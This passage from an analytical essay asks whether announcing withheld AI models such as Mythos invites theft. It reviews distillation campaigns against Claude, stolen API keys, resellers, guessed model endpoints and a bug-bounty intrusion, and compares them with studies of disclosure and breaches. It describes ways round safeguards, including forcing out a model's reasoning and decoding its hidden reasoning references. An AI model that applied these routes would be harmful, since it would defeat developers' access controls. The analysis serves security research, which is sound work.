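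But the two cases differed in other ways that could explain this. Nine weeks passed between Mythos's announcement and the general release of a model of its class, compared with less than four for Astra. Anthropic was sharing Mythos with dozens of organisations, while OpenAI spent August reducing its work with Astra. Anthropic also had a weakness unrelated to Mythos's fame. The forum members guessed the model's web address from the way the company named its other models, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. A similar intrusion into Astra may also have happened without anyone noticing it or telling a reporter.

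GPT-5.4-Cyber fits two opposing explanations equally well. OpenAI announced it calmly and nobody is known to have broken in, which is consistent with the view that publicity invites theft. But it was also the least valuable of the three models from 2026, which is consistent with the view that thieves care only about capability. The case fits less well with the idea that leaks depend mainly on how many people have access, since OpenAI meant to admit thousands. However, a user lending a friend an account is unlikely to have made the news when the model was only a version of GPT-5.4 that refused slightly fewer requests.

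Four cases are too few to prove much. Three of these models came with a loud warning, and one of those three had a known break-in. If publicity made no difference and the intruders had picked one of the four at random, they would have had a three-in-four chance of picking a loudly announced model. Even if all three loudly announced models had been broken into and only GPT-5.4-Cyber had not, choosing three of the four at random would produce that pattern a quarter of the time.

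More cases like these would not show whether announcements invite theft, because companies issue their strongest warnings about their most powerful models, which thieves would want anyway. Companies also tend to tighten security when they issue such warnings, as OpenAI did in August, which reduces successful thefts. Comparing famous models with obscure ones would therefore not separate the effect of publicity from the effects of capability and security.

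The public knows about these four models because their makers announced them. Solaiman and colleagues mention that Hugging Face decided in 2019 not to release some of its internal language models, but it is not publicly known whether anyone tried to take them. The public learned of one unreleased OpenAI model only because of the July attack on Hugging Face. Forlini reports that the model, which OpenAI has never publicly named, played a key role in the attack and that OpenAI has since deactivated it.

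OpenAI could better answer this question by counting attempts at theft or access around its April, August and September announcements, which differed in tone and in the value of the model. It would have to account for the monitoring it added in August.

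## Recorded attempts on AI models, withheld or not

No counts of that kind seem to be public. But there is a larger record of attempts on AI models in general, and most of those models were never withheld. It shows what attackers go after when nobody has called a model too dangerous to sell.

### Stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. In October 2026, outsiders got into Anthropic's business systems, and the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder. Each company said it had no sign that anyone had taken weights.

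The lack of public cases is good evidence against thefts by people who would share the weights, but poor evidence against thefts by intelligence services. Sharing weights online soon reveals that they are out, as happened in March 2023, when someone posted the restricted weights of Meta's LLaMA language model. (Meta had already shared them with approved researchers, so nobody needed to break in.) An intelligence service would run the copy on its own machines and tell nobody. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft by hobbyists has an 80% chance of becoming public and a theft by a state has a 5% chance. There would be only a 4% chance that the public heard about neither of two thefts by hobbyists, but about a 60% chance that it heard about none of ten thefts by states.

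Amateurs are probably not stealing the best models, but states could have stolen several without outsiders knowing. The record also can't show whether publicity makes the theft of model weights more likely, because there are no confirmed thefts of either famous or obscure models.

### Distillation of models on sale

Far more is public about distillation, and most of it comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three targeted Claude's reasoning or tool use, and MiniMax and Moonshot also targeted its coding. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff.

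In June Anthropic accused a much bigger company, Alibaba, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter in which Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* noted that this was more than the three earlier campaigns combined.

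Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) raised Alibaba's total to over 151 million. It described campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Models targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools | Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |
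| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network | Mostly Opus |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure given | Opus |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days | Opus 4.8 and 4.6, after an attempt on Fable |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Opus class |

The other two were SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax.

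Much of this effort went into capturing the reasoning Claude produces before it answers, which is especially useful for training another model. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to every request, then used the results to train its Qwen models. Anthropic normally returns a coded reference in place of the full reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek got round this by saving the references and getting Claude to turn them back into text in new sessions.

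All of these companies targeted models that anyone in a permitted country could buy access to. Anthropic had not called the Opus models too dangerous to release, yet developers still spent months copying them through thousands of false accounts. Moonshot even passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. A model's value alone is clearly enough to attract a very large effort to copy it.

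This doesn't show that withholding a model attracts nobody, because distillers need answers from the model and so will nearly always target models on sale, whatever else interests them. Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which fits the view that closing off access protects even a widely known model from distillation. That doesn't show how many people tried to get at Mythos in other ways.

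Zhipu's campaign is the best evidence of how a distiller chooses among targets. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, the company built hacking puzzles from public lists of software flaws and set out to copy the way leading American models solved them. It started with Fable, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

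Zhipu therefore wanted exactly the skill that Anthropic had publicised in April, but gave up on the strongest version within reach because the work was too hard. The announcement may have helped interest Zhipu in hacking skills. If so, part of the harm fell on another company, whose model became the main target. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its safeguards worked, but its account is also embarrassing in one respect, because Zhipu used Opus 4.6 to grade the other model's answers.

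Distilling a released model can also give a developer some of what it would want from a withheld one. Anthropic says its research found that a model distilled from a leading one can help people reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, but it gave no figures. If the finding is right, a company that withholds its most dangerous model but sells the next best one is still offering a partial substitute.

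### Did the campaigns grow because of Mythos?

A critic could argue from the dates that the Mythos announcement may have prompted developers to copy Anthropic, and that those who couldn't reach Mythos may have settled for Opus. The period covered by Anthropic's letter about Alibaba begins 15 days after the announcement. Moonshot's total rose from 3.4 million in the February account to 23 million for May to July, and DeepSeek's rose about eightyfold.

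That is possible, but the developers' own schedules explain the timing better. In February Anthropic said that the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched MiniMax's public product plans. Zhipu targeted hacking skills ahead of a release. Most of Xiaomi's campaign began just as a free trial of its own model was ending. The trial had given Xiaomi a large stock of users' conversations to replay through Claude. Xiaomi's campaign ran in March and April, so it may have begun before the Mythos announcement.

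Some distillers switch to the newest model more slowly than MiniMax did. Alibaba was harvesting Opus 4.6 and 4.7 while Zhipu was already using Opus 4.8, and Zhipu went back to an older model when that suited it. These developers seem to care more about what they can extract than about which model is in the news.

The totals are also an unreliable measure of growth. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter average about 640,000 a day. The September total covers an overlapping period, so the two can't be added. Even if the second total includes all of the first, about 122 million exchanges remain for the eight weeks after 5 June, or more than 2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its pace or Anthropic later traced traffic it had missed. Anthropic had strengthened its tools for detecting distillation around the launch of Fable 5 in June, so better detection probably accounts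 for some of the rise.

The trend also depends on the unit counted. Since February, distillation appears to have declined if measured by accounts but risen sharply if measured by exchanges. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account in total. At its peak, Alibaba was making nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account in a single day. Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one attempt. One developer, which Anthropic did not name, sent more than 12,000 requests to test ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Those requests could be counted as a single attempt or as more than 12,000.

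Nearly all these figures come from a company accusing its competitors. Anthropic also used the February account to argue for export controls on chips, and outsiders can't check its logs. None of the three companies it accused had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. But other developers have described similar behaviour. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways round its access restrictions, and that Google had seen distillation attempts on its Gemini models increase over a year. OpenAI and Google also compete with the Chinese developers, but it would be surprising if they and Anthropic had all invented the same problem. It seems well established that distillation is widespread, but the exact totals are less reliable.

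### Resold accounts and stolen keys

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers usually reach it through resellers, which Anthropic says are also called "transfer stations". A reseller opens thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, then sends its customers' requests through them. Many also use stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's main pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some accounts in that pool were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

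Some resellers also save the conversations that pass through their accounts and sell them to developers as training material, often without telling the people who wrote them. SenseTime bought such records. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and not MiniMax's. Anthropic inferred that MiniMax did this to collect the conversations.

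Since this market already exists, demand for a famous model could quickly lead to attempts to gain access. Someone who reads about Mythos doesn't need to know how to break in if a reseller can find a careless employee at an approved organisation. But resellers make most of their money from volume, and fifty closely watched organisations offer little of it. Anthropic's September account describes resold access only to ordinary models.

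Criminals also steal keys directly. Anthropic described a group it suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. In several break-ins, the group stole AI keys from the victims' software suppliers. An attacker then used one of those keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

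These thieves collected every key they could find and used whatever models the keys gave them access to. The critics assume that attackers compare targets, which hardly applies to someone who searches nearly two million apps by machine. A restricted model is still at risk from such people, because a key stolen from an approved user might give access to it even if the thief had never heard of it. Publicity would matter at the next step, when a thief finds an unfamiliar model on a list and decides whether to try it.

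Anthropic said it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos among the hacking cases in its September account, which date from December 2025 to August 2026. That period includes the two weeks when the forum members used Mythos Preview, so the statement gives some support to their claim that they did nothing harmful with it. The support is limited because Anthropic presented selected cases and did not mention the group.

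### Cathedral

One intrusion at Anthropic since April reached internal company data but no model. In late October 2026, The Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a security start-up founded a few months earlier by former members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, had used AI agents to break into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat.

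Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws. It got in through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and many other companies use for administration and sales. Some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models, according to the fullest summary of the Post's article, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as much smaller. It said Cathedral had tried for days to break into Anthropic's own software, failed, and then turned to the outside product, through which it reached only a limited part of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. Those systems held business contacts and basic account records for some customers. Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's AI code or the weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged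 some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

Cathedral and Anthropic also disagree about what the episode means. In its draft report, Cathedral described it as a wake-up call for American companies, since weaknesses in ordinary business software had been enough to get into one of the most advanced of them. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not fully disclosed what it did inside. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, now head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, read the report at the Post's request. He said that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but he also called the risk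 from outside applications a "huge problem for everyone" (translated from Crónica Viva's *EEUU*, 2026).

Both accounts can be factually right. The agents failed for days, then took twelve hours to find a way in through the outside software. The earlier failure matters more for the safety of the weights, although one start-up's failure doesn't show that a state would fail.

According to people familiar with the matter, Cathedral chose Anthropic to draw attention to the security problems of leading American AI developers. Cathedral also sells security tools, has at least three federal agencies as customers and was recently valued at $1.4 billion. Breaking into an obscure company would have done little to publicize those problems or sell its tools. Cathedral is therefore a clear case of an intruder drawn by fame, as the critics predict. But it was drawn by Anthropic's fame as a company, and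 nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was after Mythos. Anthropic would still have been one of the best-known AI developers if it had never announced that model.

In both this intrusion and the one in April, outsiders got in through another company. Anthropic seems to have cut off the forum members in April only when journalists told it about them, but in October it detected Cathedral through its own monitoring. If its detection has really improved, its counts of attempts from the autumn won't be comparable with those from the spring.

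### Who had something to learn

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation. These classes help identify which recorded attempts are relevant to the critics' argument.

| RAND's class | Rough resources | Closest case on record | What an announcement could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | The forum members who used Mythos | A lot in general, but these people were already hunting for unreleased models |
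| Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | People who use stolen API keys | Little, since they take what they find |
| Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, and the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI | Little for insiders, possibly more for a gang choosing its next victim |
| Routine operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Nothing confirmed, only the disputed suspicions about China and Mythos | Perhaps a higher priority for a target they already know |
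| Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | None public | Probably nothing |

The distillers don't fit this scheme, because RAND was concerned with the theft of model weights, while distillers pay for access under false names. Their resources put them closer to the bottom of the table than the top. They already follow Anthropic's releases as part of their business, so they learn little from an announcement.

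Most recorded attempts come from attackers who already knew about the models or didn't care which one they got. The attackers who should most worry critics of these announcements are smaller states and rich criminal groups that might first hear of a model from the news, but they hardly appear in the record. They may not be trying, or their attempts may be failing without becoming public.

RAND's classes are already becoming outdated. They rest on the assumption that a serious operation needs skilled people and months of work, which AI is making less true. In September Anthropic wrote that individuals had recently sustained hacking campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, and that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicated who was behind it. The start-up that got into Anthropic's business systems was a few months old. The critics' argument gets stronger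 over time because the people who learn most from an announcement, who used to be the least able to act on it, are becoming more able to do so.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes replacing broad classes of attacker with six separate attributes, such as technical sophistication, money and time horizon. These would better describe a lone attacker who has a team's abilities. But Zhang designed the scheme for judging who could misuse a published model. None of the six attributes covers how much an attacker knows about a company's unreleased models, so a study of announcements would need to add one that does.

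### Counts that could settle the matter

The most useful data are probably in the logs of Anthropic and of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds also host Claude. The forum members found Mythos partly by guessing its web address from the names of other models. A server can record each wrong guess as a request for a model that doesn't exist or that the account isn't allowed to use. Anthropic could count how many different people requested Mythos by name before its name leaked in March, between the leak and the announcement, and in the weeks afterwards.

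Anthropic could compare requests for Mythos with requests that guess at the names of models it had not announced. If requests for Mythos jumped on 7 April while the other guesses stayed level, the announcement drew people to that model. If both rose, it drew attention to the company. If neither changed, the critics would be wrong, at least about amateurs. The company should count people rather than requests, because one person with a script can make thousands of requests.

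To avoid mistaking better monitoring for more attacks, Anthropic could run its current detection rules on stored logs from February and March. OpenAI and Google could supply figures for the same weeks for comparison. Counts of phishing emails sent to staff would also help, since a spy who wants the model's weights is more likely to start with an employee than with a guessed web address.

Suppose 100 different people a week try to reach a company's restricted models. A 50% rise would be unmistakable within a month, but a 10% rise would be hard to tell from chance. Successful intrusions are too rare to compare this way. The company could therefore use its logs to tell whether an announcement produces a large increase in attempts, but not whether it makes a successful intrusion slightly more likely.

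Swindlers can exploit a famous name by offering "Mythos access" to people who can't get the real thing. Domain registrars and email providers could collect some evidence of this without any AI company's help, by counting new sites and messages that use the name and comparing them with the numbers for a model on general sale. The counts would measure public demand, although many victims would be ordinary users who never meant to break into anything.

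Researchers could also set up decoy servers, known as honeypots, that are identical except for the model they appear to offer. One might carry the name of an announced but withheld model, another the name of a model on sale and a third an invented name. Because the researchers would assign the names at random, a difference in the number of visitors would be due to the name and not to the model's real value or the company's security. The experiment would mainly catch amateurs and automated scanners, because an intelligence service is unlikely to believe that Anthropic's most dangerous model is on an unprotected server.

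To tell whether an announcement led a state to target a particular model, analysts would need to know when and why an agency first told its staff to go after it. Foreign intelligence services have that information, and the American and allied agencies that spy on them may have it too. Companies could at least tell their own governments the dates of suspected state attempts, so that analysts could compare them with the dates of leaks, private briefings and announcements.

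## What other fields show about disclosure and attack

Until companies or governments release such figures, the best measurements of whether disclosure attracts attackers come from outside AI. The closest work is on trade secrets. A company that mentions its trade secrets tells the public that it has something valuable without revealing what it is. An AI company does roughly the same when it announces a model but withholds it.

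### Companies that mention their trade secrets

Public companies in the United States don't have to say in their annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (Form 10-K) whether they have trade secrets, but many disclose that they do, partly to impress investors. In *Trade secrets and cyber security breaches*, Ettredge, Guo and Li (2018) asked whether hackers breach these companies more often after the disclosure.

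Companies that mentioned trade secrets in their annual reports were about 30% more likely to suffer a breach, one study found. Researchers searched 39,992 reports from 2006 to 2014 for the words "trade secret" and "trade secrecy", then looked for publicly known breaches in the following year. About a third of the reports, 12,542, contained one of the terms (American Accounting Association, *Firms that refer in annual reports to their trade secrets markedly increase*, 2018). The sample included 7,462 companies and 591 breaches (Diepenbrock, *Disclosing trade secrets increases risk of cyberattack, study finds*, 2018).

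The absolute difference is small because breaches were rare. If the 30% applied to every company, there would have been about 13.5 breaches per 1,000 reports without a mention and 17.6 per 1,000 with one.

The obvious objection is that companies with trade secrets have more worth stealing. A drug maker with a valuable formula would attract thieves whatever its annual report said. Ettredge and his co-authors tried to deal with this in four ways:

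- They added control variables. For example, they counted words in each report that suggested strong or weak computer security.
- They matched companies that mentioned trade secrets with companies that did not but were otherwise similar.
- They used company fixed effects, which compare a company with itself in different years. This removes the influence of anything permanent about the company, such as its industry.
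- They used an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect whether a company mentions trade secrets but have no other effect on breaches. Only the differences in mentions that this factor explains then count as evidence.

The link between mentions and breaches survived all four, which makes it much stronger evidence than a raw correlation. But Ettredge and colleagues call their work only "a first step" towards showing that disclosure attracts breaches, which seems right.

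Matching works only on characteristics that researchers can measure, and they can't measure the value of a secret. Comparing each company with itself over time is more convincing, but a company may start mentioning trade secrets in the year it develops something valuable. Thieves would then have more reason to attack it even if it had kept quiet. Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, used mentions in 10-Ks to measure how much companies rely on trade secrecy. If mentions are a good measure of that, the effect of mentioning a secret is hard to separate from the effect of having one.

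A breach may also lead a company to add a mention. A mention can serve as evidence in a later lawsuit over theft, so a company that has just been robbed has a reason to add one. Only 318 companies suffered the 591 breaches, so some were hit repeatedly. If a first breach makes both a mention and a second breach more likely, the mention will seem to have invited the second breach. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues describe a similar problem in data on security spending, which often rises with attacks because companies invest after a breach.

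The words in an annual report can also predict a breach without attracting attackers. *Corporate Innovation in the Age of Cyber Threats* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) reports that the number of cybersecurity terms in companies' 10-Ks predicted data breaches. The simplest explanation is that companies at greater risk write more about that risk.

Many of the breaches may have had little to do with trade secrets. Finance, insurance and real estate companies had about a third of the breaches, but manufacturers and service companies filed more than four-fifths of the reports that mentioned trade secrets. The sample also includes the 2013 theft of customer data from the retailer Target, and a thief looking for payment card data doesn't need to know whether a retailer has trade secrets.

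The link was stronger for younger companies and those with fewer employees. Attention may explain this, because a little-known company has the most to lose by making itself noticed. Michael Ettredge suggested a different reason to Diepenbrock, that young companies focus on growth and survival and have less time and money for security. On either explanation, the 30% may not apply to Anthropic, which was already famous in April 2026 and had much more to spend on security than most young companies. But its announcement reached far more people than a phrase in a long financial filing, and it included figures on how good the model was.

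The study is moderate evidence that mentioning a secret raises the risk of theft, but the 30% figure probably overstates the effect of the mention itself, since the most obvious biases push the figure upwards.

### Counting attacks on software flaws

Security researchers have long argued about whether to publish software flaws, and some have counted attacks before and after publication. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots to count attempts to exploit each of 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database. The counts covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers tried only 44 of the flaws. Some of these were still secret, so the attackers must have found them or heard about them privately.

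Arora and his co-authors first compared how attacks on published and secret flaws changed from one period to the next. They concluded that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, but this figure appears to result from a sign error. Their averages show attacks on published flaws falling from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but they counted this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the average effect is about 0.25. It is positive only because of one of the eight comparisons, in which attacks on secret flaws dropped sharply, and the other seven average slightly below zero.

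The researchers put more trust in a method that compares each flaw with itself over time. By that method, publication added about 0.11 attacks a day, but this figure is the difference between two estimates with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.09, so the true effect could easily be zero. The results for patches also depend on the method. Patching a published flaw added 0.17 attacks a day in one analysis and removed about 31 a day in another.

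The study is therefore weak evidence of how much publication increases attacks, but a simpler comparison is more useful. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, but only 16 days after when a patch was released at the same time. This suggests that attackers learned how to exploit flaws by studying the patches. As Arora and colleagues point out, honeypots also can't show targeted attacks on an organisation, and an attempt to steal a model's weights would be such an attack.

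*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) studied real computers instead, using the security company Symantec's records of files downloaded on 11 million Windows machines. Bilge and Dumitras identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched the old records for the same files. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had known were zero-days. On average, the attacks had gone on for 312 days before the flaw became public. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks had reached fewer than 1,000 of the machines.

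After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Part of this increase comes from a change in what Bilge and Dumitras counted. Before disclosure they counted downloads of the files they had traced, and afterwards they counted detections by antivirus software, which usually can't recognise an attack until the software's makers know about the flaw. They also had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret. Still, the change in counting probably doesn't account for the largest increases.

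The results fit the view that publicity mostly informs less capable attackers. A few groups, probably skilled ones, had typically used these flaws for months before the public knew about them, and most attackers began using them only after disclosure. But the study is weakest on the most skilled groups. It missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had found, partly because highly targeted attacks reach very few ordinary computers.

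Bilge and Dumitras also describe attackers hurrying to use a secret before it loses its value. In 2011, hackers sent the file they used against the security company RSA to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public. Someone with a stolen AI model might also hurry to use it if its maker announced a date for general release. A date that discourages theft may therefore make a thief who already has the model more dangerous for a while.

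The amount of detail disclosed also matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that attacks started sooner and reached more systems after full disclosure of flaws than after limited disclosure. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total number of attacks stayed the same, so full disclosure mostly made them happen earlier.

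### Knowing how and knowing what to want

Announcing a model gives attackers a target but, unlike publishing a flaw, doesn't show them how to attack. These findings, which would otherwise be bad news for Anthropic, therefore don't apply directly. In Bostrom's terms, the studies of flaws measure a data hazard, and the critics are worried about an attention hazard.

A simplified version of the formula in Arora and colleagues shows the difference:

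attacks = N × m × F × κ

N is the number of potential attackers, m is the share of them who know about the target, F is the share of that group who would find an attack worthwhile, and κ is the number of attacks each attacker can make. An attack is worthwhile if the expected gain is greater than the cost of getting a working exploit and using it.

Publishing a flaw raises m, and it also raises F by making exploits cheaper to get. Once somebody has written one, thousands of others can copy it. Announcing a model also raises m and may raise F by making the prize look more valuable, but it doesn't make breaking in any cheaper. Suppose either kind of news doubles the number of people who know about the target. If a published exploit also makes ten times as many of them willing to attack, the total rises twentyfold. If the announcement of a model makes only half as many again willing to try, the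 total triples. (These numbers are invented.)

Anthropic's announcement did include a little information about how to attack, by naming partners through which an outsider might reach the model. The studies of flaws apply better to the list of partners than to the rest of the announcement.

Users who hear of a flaw can also protect themselves, which makes attacks less likely to succeed, but news about a model doesn't help protect its weights.

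### Oracle's boast

Oracle's "Unbreakable" campaign is an example of publicity without technical details. The software company began advertising its software with that word in late 2001. Seven weeks into the campaign, its chief executive, Larry Ellison, said hacking attempts on its website had increased tenfold. Mark Jarvis, the head of marketing, said attacks had risen from 3,000 to 30,000 a week, according to The Irish Times' *Oracle's 'unbreakable' boast attracting hackers*.

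Both men had an obvious interest in the story. CRN's *Breaking the Unbreakable?* reported that Oracle also said none of the attempts had succeeded. Thousands of hackers failing to break in would be good publicity for software that Oracle advertised as unbreakable.

Two years later, Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, described the same increase less dramatically. *Oracle unshakable on unbreakable promise* (Chapman, 2003) reports her saying that port scans of the company's network had risen from 2,000 a week to 30,000. A port scan only checks which services a computer offers, and one person with a script can run thousands. The number of people interested in Oracle could therefore have grown by much less than tenfold.

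Jarvis said most of the attackers were trying to exploit Windows NT, although Oracle's site ran on Unix. Anyone seriously trying to embarrass Oracle would have checked which operating system the site used. The traffic sounds more like automated attacks. Two worms, Code Red and Nimda, had spread that summer and autumn by attacking Microsoft web servers, so some of the increase may have had nothing to do with Oracle's slogan.

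But Davidson blamed the campaign, saying Oracle had been "flinging down the gauntlet". Her view deserves some weight because a security chief gains little by admitting that her company's advertising made it a target. The slogan also annoyed security experts. Tim Mullen, who had publicised a new batch of holes in Oracle's software, told The Register (2002), "We all know it's breakable". It isn't clear whether the slogan made anyone look harder for holes or only made existing ones more newsworthy.

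Oracle's claim dared hackers by telling them they would fail, whereas Anthropic made no such claim about its servers. A dare appeals most to people who want to prove something, and they may care little about what they would gain access to. The Oracle case is some evidence that provocative publicity brings more attempts, mostly crude ones, but not that it brings more successful ones.

### Al-Zawahiri's memo

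On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote to Muhammad Atif, another of its leaders, about a book he had been reading on chemical and biological weapons. He said al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them from easily available materials. The two men started a weapons programme the next month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program*.

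The memo became public by chance. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter in Afghanistan, bought two used computers for $1,100 to replace a smashed laptop. Somebody had stolen both from al-Qaeda's office in Kabul the night before the city fell in November 2001, and al-Zawahiri had been the main user of one, according to ArtsJournal (2004).

This is unusually good evidence of an attacker's motives, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague before the programme began and couldn't have expected Western readers. But he was also recommending the weapons, and telling Atif how much the enemy feared them helped his case, so he may have exaggerated how much the warnings had taught him.

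Al-Qaeda was probably looking for weapons of this kind anyway. Harmouch (2026) describes the group's longstanding ambition to get chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. Western warnings may have had more effect on which weapons the group pursued first, and when, than on whether it wanted any.

Al-Zawahiri had gathered from the warnings that the weapons were easy to make. The April post on Mythos had a similar message, that engineers without security training had obtained a working exploit overnight. A criminal who read it might decide to try hacking with whatever AI model was available. The memo is therefore better evidence that warnings spread interest in a type of weapon than that they cause people to steal a particular one.

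The memo still supports the critics in one important way, because al-Qaeda was the kind of reader they have most reason to fear. It was dangerous, had some money and, by al-Zawahiri's account, was badly informed. But one memo can't show how common such readers are. Other groups heard the same warnings, and there is no record of how many ignored them.

### When China blocked Instagram

Critics could also argue that refusing to release something makes people want it more. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) studied China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014, using records of millions of individual actions by social media users before and after the block.

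China's block on Instagram led millions of people to get virtual private networks (VPNs), software that reaches blocked sites through computers abroad. By 30 September, four of the 50 most popular free iPhone apps in China were VPNs, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*. With a VPN, people could also use Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. Many joined these sites, and some who had shown no interest in politics began reading about protests in Hong Kong.

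Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect and distinguish it from the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people want to see it. In a gateway effect, fewer people use the blocked site, nobody becomes newly interested in it, and those who get round the block were already in the habit of using it. According to Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, the study found that 53% of active Instagram users kept their access. If so, nearly half lost it, even though a VPN was fairly easy to get and China was not punishing people for using one.

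The gateway effect can't explain interest in Mythos in April, because the public had never used the model and had no habit to keep up. The effect fits the resellers in China better. Developers who go to a reseller for ordinary Claude then have a supplier who might later offer them something restricted.

The Streisand effect is closer to what the critics have in mind. Margaret Roberts told Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, that visible censorship signals that a government has something to hide and can draw people towards the censored material. In one example from the 2018 paper, French intelligence allegedly asked for part of an online encyclopedia article to be removed, and the article became the most viewed page on the site. But people remember the cases that backfired, so these examples don't show how often suppression increases demand. Stealing a model is also difficult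 and illegal, whereas reading a web page takes seconds and is rarely a crime, so even a large rise in curiosity might produce few additional thefts.

### How well the evidence carries over

The table ranks the evidence by how much we can learn from it about a withheld AI model. A large, careful study can rank low if it measures something else.

| Rank | Evidence | What carries over | Main problem |
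|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ettredge and colleagues on trade secrets | Companies revealed that they had something valuable but not how to get it, and the outcome was actual breaches | The companies may simply have had more to steal |
| 2 | Al-Zawahiri's memo | A dangerous group said that its enemies' warnings had caught its attention | One man's account, about making a weapon and not stealing one |
| 3 | Oracle's campaign | Publicity about one company, followed by more attempts on it | The company's own figures, probably inflated by automated scans |
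| 4 | Hobbs and Roberts on Instagram | A restriction on access led people to look for ways round it | The users already had the habit, and getting round the block was easy |
| 5 | Bilge and Dumitras on zero-days | Skilled attackers were ahead of the public, and disclosure brought in the rest | Disclosure told attackers how to attack |
| 6 | Arora and colleagues on honeypots | Attackers seem to learn from technical details | The same problem, no view of targeted attacks and unstable results |

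Only the trade secrets study provides a number that could be applied to an AI model. If its 30% is entirely causal and an announcement makes an adversary 30% faster at getting a comparable capability, defenders in the illustrative six-month race based on Commey's formula would have to deploy protection about 9% faster to compensate. They would need a smaller speedup if the announcement sped up only theft, because the adversary's other routes to the capability would be no faster.

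## Whether a company can stay quiet, and what silence costs

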